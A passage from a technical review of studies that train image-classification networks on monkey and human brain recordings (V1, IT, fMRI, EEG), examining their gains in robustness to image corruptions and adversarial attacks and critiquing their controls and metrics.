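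The shuffled targets did affect training, since they lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points. But if MTL-Shuffled gains no robustness, this shows only that unpredictable targets don't help. Predictable targets from a source other than cortex, such as the responses of an untrained network, might help as much as the monkey data, and the study has no such control.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

The group used existing software to apply the ImageNet-C corruptions to tiny ImageNet, leaving out glass blur because it takes too long to compute. For each corruption $c$ they averaged a network's accuracy $A_c$ over five levels of severity and five training runs, then calculated the score

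$$\frac{1}{14}\sum_{c=1}^{14} \frac{A_c}{A_c^{\text{Baseline}}}.$$

The Baseline scores 100% by definition. In the appendix, which averages over three training runs, MTL-Monkey scores 118% and MTL-Shuffled 98%.

The score averages ratios, so a score of 118% doesn't mean that the network classifies 18% more of the corrupted images correctly. Small changes in accuracy can affect the score a lot on corruptions where every network does badly. On defocus blur, the plotted accuracies are only about 1% to 3%, and random guessing would give 0.5%. A rise from 2% to 3% there would count as a 50% improvement, whereas a rise from 40% to 41% on brightness changes would count as 2.5%.

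MTL-Monkey improved mainly on noise, blur and digital corruptions. It scored best on pixelation and in the middle on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. It did no better than the Baseline on the weather group (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and its worst result was on reduced contrast, which belongs to the digital group. Noise and pixelation mainly disturb fine detail, while fog and low contrast weaken the whole image, so this pattern would fit a network that relies more on coarse detail. Safarani and colleagues note that a network with a hand-built imitation of V1 at its front (Dapello and colleagues, 2020) was also weaker on weather than on the other groups. They take this similarity as support for the view that their network acquired properties of V1.

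The appendix also includes a network co-trained on the recorded responses themselves, which scored 109%. The group gives two reasons why predicted responses worked better. The predictive model removes the variation between repeats, and it supplies targets for the same 100,000 images that the network classifies, whereas the recordings cover only 24,000 other images. In the mouse study, part of the gain could have come from the smoothness of the predictive model. The network co-trained on recorded spikes did not use a predictive model for its targets, and it still gained about half as much as MTL-Monkey.

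If the V1 data cause the gain, networks that predict V1 better should be more robust. To test this, the group trained five networks at each of twelve ratios of neural to classification data, from 1:15 to 5:1. They then fitted a linear regression to the 60 networks, predicting the robustness score from accuracy on clean images and the fraction of the explainable variance in real V1 responses that the network predicts. Both were strongly associated with robustness ($p < 10^{-4}$). The coefficient for V1 prediction was 54.72, so a network that explains a further tenth of the explainable variance scores about 5.5 points higher at the same clean accuracy.

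The same regression on shuffled networks gave a coefficient of 0.26 ($p = 0.034$). More training on shuffled responses improved robustness only slightly, which counts against the idea that any second task would be enough. However, the regression can't separate the effect of predicting V1 well from other effects of giving the neural task more data, since changing the ratio changes both.

The standard remedy for corruptions is data augmentation, which adds corrupted images to the training set. Safarani and colleagues call it simple and effective but point out that it helps less with corruptions missing from the training set, and they hope that co-training can eventually replace it. In their comparison, the Oracle was also the most accurate network on clean images, though it had the advantage of training on the same corruptions used in the test. They did not test whether co-training on macaque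 V1 protects against adversarial attacks.

### What the shared layers respond to

To find out what had changed in the network, the group developed a way to show which parts of an image matter most to a layer. They took a noisy photograph $x_0$ and computed the output $f(x_0)$ of conv-3-1. They then searched for an image that reproduces this output with limited contrast:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(x_0)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\|^2 \le r^2.$$

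If $r$ is large enough, $x_0$ itself is a solution. If $r$ is smaller than the norm of $x_0$, the search has to concentrate its limited contrast where the layer is most sensitive.

A second-order approximation shows how this works. Near $x_0$ the loss is about $\tfrac12 (x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0)$, where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the layer's output departs from $f(x_0)$ as the image changes in each direction. Each eigenvector of $H$ is a pattern of pixels, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures the layer's sensitivity to that pattern. If the noisy photograph contains an amount $v_{0i}$ of pattern $i$, the reconstruction contains

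$$v_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma}\,v_{0i},$$

where $\gamma$ grows as the contrast limit tightens. With $\gamma = 1$, a pattern with a sensitivity of 9 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with a sensitivity of 0.1 keeps 9%. Noise that survives in the reconstruction is noise to which the layer is sensitive.

At a medium contrast limit, the Baseline's reconstructions retained more background noise than those of MTL-Monkey, the Oracle and MTL-Oracle. The two Oracle networks tended to preserve the whole picture, whereas MTL-Monkey emphasised edges and object outlines slightly more. These are judgements by eye on a few images. The group also used one optimisation method for the three co-trained networks and another for the Baseline and the Oracle, which could account for some of the visible differences. This problem does not affect the comparison between MTL-Monkey and MTL-Oracle.

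A network could suppress pixel noise just by blurring the image, since pixel noise contains a lot of fine detail. An image can be broken down into waves of different spatial frequencies, each with an amplitude and a phase. Blurring lowers the amplitudes of the high-frequency waves but doesn't change the phases. To test whether this kind of filtering explained MTL-Monkey's reconstruction, Safarani and colleagues gave the noisy photograph the reconstruction's amplitudes and kept its original phases. If the layer only filtered by frequency, the result would have matched the reconstruction. Instead, it had more background noise and weaker edges. They conclude that a change in frequency sensitivity may contribute but doesn't explain everything.

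The emphasis on outlines suggested a link with saliency, the tendency of some parts of a scene to draw the eye. One theory holds that V1 itself computes which parts stand out. The group took 70 clean ImageNet photographs and used DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look, to mark the salient region of each. They then calculated the share $\varrho$ of an image's total squared contrast that lies in that region, for the original and for the reconstruction, and expressed the increase as a fraction of the largest possible one:

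$$\bar\varrho = \frac{\varrho_{\text{reconstruction}} - \varrho_{\text{original}}}{1-\varrho_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the salient region has 40% of the contrast in the original and 55% in the reconstruction, the value is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25.

At low and medium contrast limits, MTL-Monkey concentrated more contrast in the salient regions than the Baseline or the Oracle did. The spectral control came closer to MTL-Monkey but stayed below it for most images. The group stresses that this finding is correlational. The Oracle is robust without the same emphasis on salient regions, so robustness doesn't require it. If the emphasis does help MTL-Monkey, the two networks are robust for different reasons.

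### Other ways of matching macaque V1

Two related studies used a different set of V1 recordings and looked mainly at accuracy on clean images. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) matched the network's similarities between images to those in the V1 recordings, as in the mouse study. Their public dataset contains 392 neurons from three anaesthetised macaques, recorded over ten sessions while 270 natural images appeared for 100 milliseconds each. They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with four convolutional blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, to classify CIFAR-100 images.

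The training loss was the classification loss plus a neural term, the squared differences between the two similarity tables, calculated in the V1 block. For the first 10 of 100 training epochs (passes through the training set), the group kept readjusting the neural term's weight to hold it at a fixed ratio $r$ to the classification loss. They then dropped the neural term. At the best ratio, 0.1, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 46.5% to 49.7%. Using larger ratios or applying the V1 target to later blocks produced smaller gains or reduced accuracy.

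Federer and colleagues describe the gain as modest but consistent across networks and training methods, but its size varied a good deal. When they replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, the network trained without neural data reached 49.2% and the one trained with it reached 50.1%. Switching to Adam alone thus gave most of the improvement that neural data had given under plain gradient descent.

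The content of the recordings also mattered little. The group shuffled each neuron's responses across images separately, and the resulting similarity table raised accuracy nearly as much as the intact one. Tables built from random numbers did less well, even when the numbers had the mean and standard deviation of the V1 responses (0.495 and 0.582). In another control, the group raised the mean to 5. This makes the target similarities much higher because the group doesn't subtract the average response before computing cosines. Two random vectors whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ have an expected cosine of about $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.42 with the V1 values and 0.99 with a mean of 5. The layer has to keep images moderately far apart to match the first target, but has to make them almost identical to match the second. Much of the benefit of a V1 target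 may therefore come from the typical similarity it sets.

This study tested robustness to wrong training labels, not to altered images. The group mislabeled 10% to 50% of the training images, and networks with the neural term then classified the test images better than those without it. Random tables with V1-like statistics helped here too.

Zylberberg and another member of that group, Alona Fyshe, later took part in a study with a more flexible loss. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, object that similarity matching forces an entire layer to resemble about a hundred neurons that respond to only part of the visual field. It also gives noisy neurons the same weight as reliable ones, at least in the form that Federer and colleagues used. Their alternative starts from canonical correlation analysis. Given the layer's activity $x$ and the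 recorded activity $y$ for the same images, the method finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that maximise the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{a^\top \Sigma_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma_{yy}\, b}},$$

where each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. It then finds further pairs of weights in the same way. In the deep version, $x$ and $y$ first pass through separate small networks, so the relation between them need not be linear. The neural loss is the negative average of ten such correlations. With weight $\lambda$, the total is $\lambda L_{\text{DCCA}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{CE}}$.

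Pirlot and colleagues used the same recordings, but included responses to 956 images, some of them artificial gratings, and averaged the responses over 20 showings. They reduced each session to 80 principal components, the combinations of neurons that capture the most variance, and joined the ten sessions into 800 values per image. With $\lambda = 0.5$, CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%. The share of images it placed in the right one of 20 broader groups, such as small mammals, rose from 59% to 64.5%.

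Shuffled responses again came within 0.4 points of the real ones. One likely reason is that the method is flexible. Its two side networks each have three layers of 1,024 units, so with only 956 images they can probably learn to correlate arbitrary pairings, as long as the V1 block keeps the images distinguishable. The gain was also smaller in a stronger classifier. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, improved from 68.1% to 68.6% at best, and weights of 0.25 or more made it worse.

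Pirlot and colleagues also attacked their networks with the single-step fast gradient sign method. The regularized networks were more accurate than the unregularized one under weak and moderate attacks, but the difference disappeared under strong ones. Some of that advantage comes from their five-point lead on clean images. The comparison between intact and shuffled responses is more informative because those two networks were almost equally accurate before the attack, and the one regularized with intact responses was more accurate under attack. The group concludes that the detailed content of the V1 responses, and not only their statistics, protects the network.

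That evidence is thin. The two networks had different neural weights, 0.5 and 0.75, and a single-step attack is much weaker than PGD. The paper gives the size of the attack only as a strength factor. The regularized networks kept their lead up to a strength of 0.75. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale that would be 191 grey levels, so the paper probably uses a different scale, and its results can't be compared with those from the mouse study. In a further test, where every network had a weight of 0.75, training on the intact V1 responses gave the most protection against weak attacks, but training on random numbers gave more protection than V1 against stronger ones.

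## Aligning late network layers with macaque IT

The V1 experiments mainly changed the early layers of a network, and any benefit had to pass through later layers that learned from classification alone. Dapello, Kar and colleagues instead applied the neural target near the end of the network in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023). Previous research had shown that the activity of a population of IT neurons predicts primates' object recognition very accurately, so the group tested whether a network with IT-like late layers would also behave more like a primate. Networks that resembled macaque IT more closely withstood weak adversarial attacks better and made errors more like people's. These gains extended to images in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the training recordings.

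### Fine-tuning CORnet-S on IT recordings

Dapello and colleagues recorded from IT in six rhesus macaques, using electrode arrays that stayed implanted between sessions. They trained on data from three of the animals and tested on data from the other three. Their network was CORnet-S, a deeper relative of CORnet-Z with the same four blocks. It had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and they fine-tuned it by continuing its training with a new loss, allowing every layer to change. The neural loss acts on the IT block, and its gradient also reaches the earlier blocks.

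The loss combined a classification term with a term that falls as the CKA between the network's IT block and the recordings rises. A small example shows what this rewards. Suppose an IT site responds alike to images 1 and 2, and alike to images 3 and 4, so that its responses, after subtracting the mean, are (1, 1, −1, −1). The network has one feature with exactly this pattern and another with the pattern (b, −b, b, −b), which separates images to which the IT site responds alike. The formula for CKA then reduces to

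$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^4}}.$$

The value is 0.24 with b = 2, 0.71 with b = 1, and 0.97 with b = 0.5, so the network can improve its match by weakening the feature that has no counterpart in IT. This may make the network more robust if an attacker can easily manipulate that feature, but the classifier after the IT block can restore the feature's influence by giving it a larger weight.

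Dapello and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained networks, each with six weightings of the two terms, which gave them 30 fine-tuned networks to compare.

They also trained networks on two meaningless targets, the table of IT responses with the images shuffled and a table of random Gaussian numbers. Matching these targets under CKA requires different representations. Shuffling the images keeps the clusters in the IT data but puts the wrong images in them. Random numbers, if there are many for each image, make all images about equally dissimilar, so a network that matched them would have no clusters. The shuffled target is the closer control because it differs from the real one only in which response goes with which image.

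### Similarity to IT, attacks and human errors

The group measured each network's similarity to IT on animals and images not used for training. This matters because a network could match the training recordings partly by fitting their noise or the particular neurons that the electrodes happened to reach, neither of which would help it match another animal. According to MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* (the university's own account of the work), the aligned network better matched the IT of a monkey that had contributed no training data, even for new images. The network had therefore learned something that different macaques have in common.

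To test robustness, the group attacked the networks with PGD under an L-infinity budget of 1/1020, a quarter of one grey level. Mądry and colleagues allowed 32 times as much, eight grey levels, on CIFAR10. Saving the attacked image in a file that stores whole grey levels would undo the attack, because rounding would restore every pixel's original value. The test shows whether one network is more fragile than another, but not whether either would resist an attacker with a realistic budget.

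Comparing a network's errors with human errors is a stricter test than counting how often a network and a person are both right. *Large scale, high resolution comparison of the core visual object recognition* (Rajalingham, 2018) makes this comparison using more than a million trials with 1,472 people and five macaques. The observers saw 2,400 images and chose which of two objects each image showed, such as a dog or a bear. The 24 objects gave 276 possible pairs. Classifiers trained on categories predicted fairly well which objects primates confuse with each other. A harder test is whether classifiers and primates also struggle with the same individual images.

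Dapello and colleagues used a measure of this kind called i2n. For each image and each wrong alternative, they scored how well an observer told the two objects apart, then subtracted the average score for that pair. If people score 2.0 on average at telling bears from dogs, but only 1.2 on one picture of a bear, that picture has a value of −0.8. Subtracting the average removes the general difficulty of the pair, so a network's values match people's only if the same pictures are unusually hard or easy for both.

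Across the training conditions, networks more similar to IT made errors more like those of humans, a correlation the group calls strong. These networks were also more robust to attack.

This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated networks because the group varied the weight of the neural term and observed the results. But the 30 networks come from only six weightings and five starting points, so they are not 30 independent tests. The correlation also does not measure how much accuracy under attack improved, since even a near-perfect correlation could accompany a small gain. James DiCarlo, who led the research, told MIT News that stronger attacks could still fool the network, but that they can fool people too.

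The shuffled and random targets help test whether the gain in robustness depends on IT's responses. If these targets had protected networks as well as the real recordings did, the resulting networks would have been robust but dissimilar to IT, and similarity would have been a poor guide to robustness. The group reports that robustness rose with similarity to IT across all its training conditions, which suggests that the content of the recordings matters, though this evidence is indirect. In the mouse study, the intact target did better than the shuffled one, but the shuffled one still accounted for about half of the gain.

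*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) offers evidence that robust networks do not always come to resemble IT. It compares networks with macaque V4 and IT by comparing the decisions decoded from each, image by image. Nine networks fine-tuned for adversarial robustness on ImageNet were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, and they had become much less similar to the ordinary networks. Adversarial training evidently makes networks robust in a way that does not depend on resembling IT. This doesn't contradict the result with CORnet-S, since matching IT could be another way to make a network robust.

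### The failure on new object categories

Jain and colleagues describe the images in the IT training set as artificial pictures of single objects from ten categories, including bears, elephants and faces. Dapello and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks on held-out images of this kind and on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Robustness and agreement with human errors improved on both, but not for object categories outside the IT training set.

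The lack of a robustness gain on new categories is the most informative result in the study, because it narrows down what the network can have learned. If alignment had taught the network to ignore fine detail, much as a slight blur would, or given it some other general property of early processing, it would have protected pictures of guitars as well as pictures of elephants. People cope with slightly altered pictures of all sorts of things, so a network that had acquired whatever makes human vision robust should have become more robust on new categories too.

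The improvement carried over to new images, a new style of image and macaques whose recordings were not used in training, so the network did not simply memorise its training images. It seems to have learned a better representation of certain objects, one that holds up when their appearance changes but has little effect on anything else.

This outcome is unsurprising given the CKA loss. Suppose a feature in the IT block responds only to guitar strings, and no training image contains a guitar. The feature then has the same value for every training image, so subtracting the mean turns it into a column of zeros that contributes nothing to CKA. However fragile the feature is, the neural loss does nothing to weaken or stabilize it, and an attacker can exploit it when the network is shown a guitar. A richer loss would not help, because the recordings contain no information about how IT responds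 to guitars.

Fine-tuning could also be partly to blame. A network that continues training on a narrow set of images may improve its features for those images at the expense of others, which could cancel a small general benefit. More varied classification images might prevent this without new recordings. Fixing missing coverage would require recording responses to more kinds of object, and Dapello and colleagues do ask for larger datasets.

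### A larger test with AlexNet

Djambazovska (2023) tried alignment with much more data in *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision*, a master's thesis for the Swiss university EPFL, done in Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard Medical School. The thesis isn't wholly independent of the CORnet-S study, because Kohitij Kar, one of that study's two lead authors, co-supervised two of her projects. She describes her data as recordings from over 4,300 IT sites in five macaques, with about 700,000 images whose distribution resembled ImageNet's. Because the images were varied, the thesis is a natural follow-up to the failure on new categories.

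She started from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and compared four versions of it.

| Network | Further training | How it classifies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | AlexNet's own final layers |
| Control | ImageNet images only | AlexNet's own final layers |
| Multitask | ImageNet images and IT responses | AlexNet's own final layers |
| Neural | IT responses only | A separate linear classifier for CIFAR10 |

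Instead of CKA, Djambazovska used a readout that predicts the response of every site, as in co-training on V1. It compresses the 9,216 outputs of AlexNet's convolutional part to 3,000 features and makes its predictions from those. The loss is $\alpha L_{\text{MSE}} + \beta L_{\text{CE}}$, where $L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the error of these predictions and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss. For the Multitask network she kept $\beta$ at 1 and tried 1, 2 and 10 for $\alpha$. Three macaques supplied the training data, with 50,000 images each, and she tested on later sessions and on the other two animals.

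Alignment made the networks better at predicting IT in new sessions and in at least one new animal. The Control network became slightly worse, so the improvement did not come from more training on ImageNet. Too much weight on the neural data eventually did harm. In the macaque with the fewest and least reliable sites, the Multitask network with $\alpha = 10$ ended up below the Baseline.

Djambazovska tested a wider range of image changes than the CORnet-S study did. Relative to the Baseline, the Multitask network's accuracy rose by 27.67% on images with elastic distortions, which stretch and bend the picture, and by 12.74% on randomly rotated images. It fell a little under Gaussian noise and more under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns pixels black or white. This is almost the reverse of the V1 results, where networks gained most clearly on noise. The pattern would fit the idea that IT data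 mainly conveys tolerance to changes in an object's shape and position, but the evidence is too weak to support that reading. Djambazovska altered half of all pixels in the salt-and-pepper test, so any version of AlexNet probably got too few answers right for the differences to mean much.

The comparison is also with the Baseline, although the thesis includes a Control network for this purpose. The Multitask network did better on unaltered images too, so some or all of its advantage on distorted images may come from the extra ImageNet training.

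The problem is worse because the thesis gives conflicting sources for the extra classification images. Djambazovska writes in one place that they came from ImageNet's training set, and in another that 150,000 of them came from its validation set. The standard validation set has only 50,000 images, so either the second statement is a mistake or she used each image about three times. Her 10,000 test images also came from the validation set. If the network was trained on them, its higher accuracy on them would be unsurprising, whether or not they were distorted. The Control network would have had the same advantage, so comparing against it would still be fair.

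Under PGD attacks, the Multitask network was more accurate than both the Baseline and the Control, and at budgets above 0.2 its robustness tended to increase with $\alpha$. This is the best evidence in the thesis that IT data helped against attacks on a broad set of categories. But the thesis doesn't include a network trained on shuffled responses, so we can't tell whether the content of the recordings was responsible or any second task would have done the same.

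The result of the attack on the Neural network is more striking but harder to believe. With a budget of 0.2, the Baseline's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 20%, while the Neural network stayed close to its accuracy on clean images. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, 0.2 is 51 grey levels. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost almost half its accuracy at eight grey levels. A network that never trained on adversarial examples is unlikely to do so much better, so probably either the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist or the budget refers to a different scale.

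Djambazovska writes that she directed this attack at the linear classifier, so it may have changed the features entering the classifier rather than the pixels of the image. The relative size of a 0.2 change would then depend on the scale of each network's features, and the test would be weak evidence about robustness to adversarial images. The step size of 0.1 is also coarse for PGD because it is half the budget.

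The amount of data is also uncertain. The thesis's figures for individual animals add up to 5,334 sites and about 791,000 images, more than the totals in its text. One macaque has 1,945 sites, although each array had only 32 to 128 channels, so the count may include the same electrodes in more than one session. The image counts may contain repeats too. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), whose team includes Kreiman and others connected with the thesis data, published macaque IT responses to over 300,000 images, of which only 8,233 were different photographs. If Djambazovska counted in a similar way, her networks learned from far fewer than 700,000 different images.

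She calls the improvement in robustness relatively small. She also suggests aligning the earlier layers with V1, V2 and V4 at the same time, and DiCarlo named alignment at several stages as a key next step for his group.

### Aligning V1, V4 and IT together

Jain and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026, with disappointing results for IT. They trained CORnet-Z to classify CIFAR-100 while aligning its V1, V4 and IT blocks with macaque recordings, one at a time or all together. The V1 data came from 166 neurons and the V4 data from 88 sites. For each condition, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared each with an unaligned network that had the same starting point. They tested the networks on 19 corruptions and corrected for multiple comparisons, since 19 tests at the usual threshold would produce about one false positive on average.

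With deep canonical correlation analysis, the loss that Pirlot and colleagues had used for V1, aligning the network with IT alone significantly improved accuracy on two corruptions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Aligning it with V1 alone, V4 alone or all three areas did not significantly improve accuracy on any corruption. This fits the idea that IT is a better target than V1, but only two of the 19 tests with IT showed a significant improvement.

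The group then replaced this loss with two others, keeping all three areas. Both come from self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels, and both compare the network's representation of an image with the recorded response to it after each has passed through a small side network. InfoNCE rewards the network when its representation of an image is closer to the response to that image than to the responses to other images. It produced one significant improvement, on images with reduced contrast, although the paper's abstract gives the number as two. VICReg did best, with improvements on contrast, colour saturation, fog and frost. Its loss is

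$$L = 2\,s(Z,Z') + 2\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + c(Z)+c(Z'),$$

where $Z$ holds the outputs of the side network for the images and $Z'$ those for the recordings. The term $s$ is the average squared distance between the two outputs for the same image. On its own it would have a trivial solution, in which every image gives the same output. The term $v$ prevents this by penalising any output unit that varies too little across images, and $c$ penalises units that duplicate each other.

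The network of Safarani and colleagues matched or fell below its baseline on corruptions including fog, frost and contrast. Later areas may therefore supply what V1 lacks. But Jain and colleagues did not test VICReg on single areas, so the change of loss could equally explain the difference.

The results of their controls with permuted neural data differed by loss. With InfoNCE, permuting the data made no difference, so the content of the recordings can't explain its one gain. With VICReg, the intact data did significantly better on nine of the 19 corruptions. With canonical correlation analysis, permuted data did much worse on all 19, even though aligning all three areas with the intact data had brought no gain. The permuted targets were harmful, and the real recordings only avoided that harm. A large gap between intact and permuted data therefore doesn't show that brain data make a network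 more robust unless the network also outperforms an unaligned one.

Pirlot and colleagues saw almost no such gap in clean accuracy with the same loss, but they had only 956 images. Jain and colleagues had 7,250 image-response pairs for V1 and 3,200 images for V4 and IT. These larger datasets are harder to memorise, which may be why the permuted targets disrupted their networks more.

Jain and colleagues offer several reasons why they saw less benefit from IT than Dapello and colleagues did. CORnet-Z is much shallower than CORnet-S, had not been pretrained on ImageNet, and reached only about 45% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images. The loss also differed, and they suggest that the images in the earlier study, which showed single objects from a few categories, may have evoked more consistent responses. The tests differed too, since one group measured resistance to tiny adversarial changes and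 the other measured accuracy on visibly degraded images. CIFAR-100 also has a hundred categories, many more than the IT recordings cover. If IT alignment helps only with the kinds of object the monkeys saw, averaging over all hundred categories would hide most of the benefit.

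## Using human fMRI and EEG as the training target

A shortage of varied images limited the IT experiments. Human volunteers can view far more kinds of photograph, and recording from them with fMRI or EEG requires no surgery. In 2024 one group trained classifiers on fMRI responses from seven regions of the human visual cortex, and another group used EEG. Both groups' networks became harder to attack. Training on fMRI responses from later regions improved robustness more than training on those from early ones. The EEG gains were modest, and networks trained on shuffled or random signals also became somewhat more robust.

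### What human recordings offer and what they lose

*Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks of animal data. Collecting the data is invasive and costly, some of the animals were under anaesthetic, and the images they saw often lacked variety. EEG is cheaper and easier to record, and there are large public sets of human responses to colour photographs. Human data also better fit the argument for copying the brain, because that argument starts from what human observers see.

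The main loss compared with single-neuron recordings is resolution. Suppose a voxel contained only two neurons. The first gives a response of 10 to image A and 2 to image B, and the second gives 2 to A and 10 to B. Recordings of each neuron distinguish the images, but the voxel's total is 12 for both, so a network can match it without representing the difference. Real voxels contain so many neurons that differences rarely cancel completely, but much of the fine detail disappears. This loss could matter less than it seems, since pooling also averages out some of the neurons' independent noise.

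Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, had already used fMRI in a simpler way. Their data came from one adult who viewed 1,386 colour photographs, and they used 1,427 voxels in seven higher visual regions. They trained classifiers that separate two categories, for which the usual penalty is the hinge loss,

$$\max(0,\, 1-yz),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, 1 or −1, and $z$ is the classifier's output. An image with the label 1 incurs no penalty at an output of 1.5, a penalty of 0.6 at 0.4, and a penalty of 1.4 at −0.4. Fong and colleagues weighted each training image's penalty according to the fMRI activity it had evoked. The brain data thus determined how much each image counted in training, but did not tell the classifier how to represent it.

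### Guiding a network with seven brain regions

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, trained a network's internal representation directly. They retitled the paper *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* when they revised it in 2025. Their recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI responses to everyday photographs, recorded at 7 tesla with 1.8-millimetre voxels. The main results use the participant with the cleanest data, who saw 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times.

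The group used V1, V2, V4 and four regions beyond V4 along the ventral stream, the pathway from V1 to the areas that support object recognition. Of these four, VO responds more to objects, PHC responds more to scenes, and LO processes whole shapes. TO, which lies in front of LO, responds to motion, and some studies also link it to three-dimensional shape.

For each region, the group reduced the voxel responses to the principal components that explained 95% of the variance, which left 1,084 numbers per image for V1. They then trained a ResNet18 to predict these numbers on 8,859 of the photographs and tested it on the other 982. The trained models supplied neural targets for ImageNet photographs that the participant had never seen.

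The classifier was another ResNet18, already trained on a large image collection, which now had to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet categories. The group chose the categories that best matched the content of the fMRI photographs. Two output layers received the activity $z_i$ of the penultimate layer for image $x_i$. One of them, $f^t$, estimated the category $y_i$, and the other, $f^n$, estimated the neural response. The loss was

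$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell\left(f^t(z_i),y_i\right)+\alpha\left\|f^n(z_i)-g(x_i)\right\|_2^2\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $g$ is the fixed predictive model of one region. This is co-training, as in the macaque V1 study, but with the readout at the end of the network, so the neural loss can change every layer before it. The group removed the neural output before attacking the network.

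All seven guided networks withstood PGD better than the controls did. The gains were about equal for V1 and V2, larger for V4, larger still for LO, VO and PHC, and largest for TO. The order was the same under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller. The group also froze the networks and trained a decoder to write captions from their features. Attacks on the captions produced the same order. Data from three other participants gave a similar order.

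The size of the gains is harder to judge because the 2024 paper plots accuracy under attack as a fraction of accuracy on clean images. A network that falls from 80% to 20% scores 0.25, and one that falls from 60% to 18% scores 0.30, even though it classifies fewer attacked images correctly. A small loss of clean accuracy can therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, mainly test whether a preference for certain spatial frequencies explains the gains, but they also summarise the earlier results differently, by plotting accuracy against seven attack budgets, from one to seven grey levels, and measuring the area under the curve. The order of the regions is again clear, with little variation across five training runs. The area does not show which budgets produced the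 largest gains, but they describe the differences as prominent at four grey levels, which is sixteen times the budget of the attacks on CORnet-S.

### Controls for the fMRI result

The group compared the guided networks with four others. One had no neural target, one had a random target, and two had V1 or TO targets computed from the wrong images. All four were about equally easy to attack.

The group used the outputs of an untrained predictive model as the random target, a control that the macaque V1 study lacked. This target did affect training, since the network's representation differed noticeably from those of the other controls, but it didn't make the network more robust. However, the 2026 paper describes the random target as unstructured noise, which would be a much weaker control because a network can't predict noise from an image.

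The shuffled controls are weak too, as in the macaque V1 study. During training, the predictive model received a randomly chosen image instead of the classifier's input, so the classifier could not predict its targets.

None of these controls shows that the useful information has to come from a brain. The predictive models learned from thousands of everyday photographs, and a model trained to predict people's labels for those photographs might also be a good target. The order of the regions is better evidence for the value of cortical data than the advantage over the controls. The seven predictive models had the same basic architecture and learned from the same photographs, so the differences between their effects most likely come from the recordings.

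Shao and colleagues also asked whether ordinary regularization could explain the gains. They searched each image's L-infinity neighbourhood for the point where the loss changed most steeply. The slopes were gentler in the guided networks than in the controls, and mostly gentlest in networks guided by later regions. They then trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, to produce a similar range of slopes.

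The guided networks differed from the weight-decay networks in two ways. First, when images combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli, networks guided by later regions chose the outline more often than the weight-decay networks did. People almost always choose the outline. Second, the guided networks resisted adversarial examples made on the unguided network better than weight-decay networks with similar slopes did. But the weight-decay networks represented images much as the unguided network did, which makes such examples more likely to transfer to them. The second result is therefore good evidence that guidance changes the representation, but weaker evidence of robustness to attacks aimed at the guided network itself.

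### Whether the order reflects the visual hierarchy

Shao and colleagues interpret the order as a sign that representations become more robust along the ventral stream. They acknowledge that TO also had the best fMRI signal and the most accurate predictive model. In the mouse study, a cleaner target gave a larger gain, and the same could be true here. One could test this by adding noise to the TO data until they were only as reliable as the V1 data.

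TO is also an unusual choice for the end of the ventral stream, because researchers know it mainly as a motion area. The group included it because TO and LO together cover a larger region involved in recognising objects. The rise from V1 and V2 through V4 to LO, VO and PHC doesn't depend on TO, so that part of the result is more reliable.

The choice of layer may also matter. The group matched every region to the penultimate layer, which averages each feature over the whole image. This layer may be a poor match for V1 because averaging loses much of the information about position. The macaque V1 studies used early layers. The fMRI experiment therefore shows that later regions are better targets for the end of a network, but a V1 target might do better near the beginning.

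Later visual areas send signals back to V1, and fMRI is too slow to separate this feedback from V1's first response to the image. Some of the robustness that the network gained from V1 data may therefore have come from processing in those later areas.

### Co-training on EEG

Guo and colleagues used EEG from ten people who viewed 16,540 photographs from THINGS, a collection of pictures sorted by type of object. The photographs covered 1,654 categories. The group averaged the responses to four showings of each photograph and kept 17 electrodes over the back of the head. Each electrode's response had 100 time points, from 200 milliseconds before the picture appeared to 800 milliseconds after, so the target for each image had 1,700 values. Every training image had its own recording, so the group didn't need a model to predict responses.

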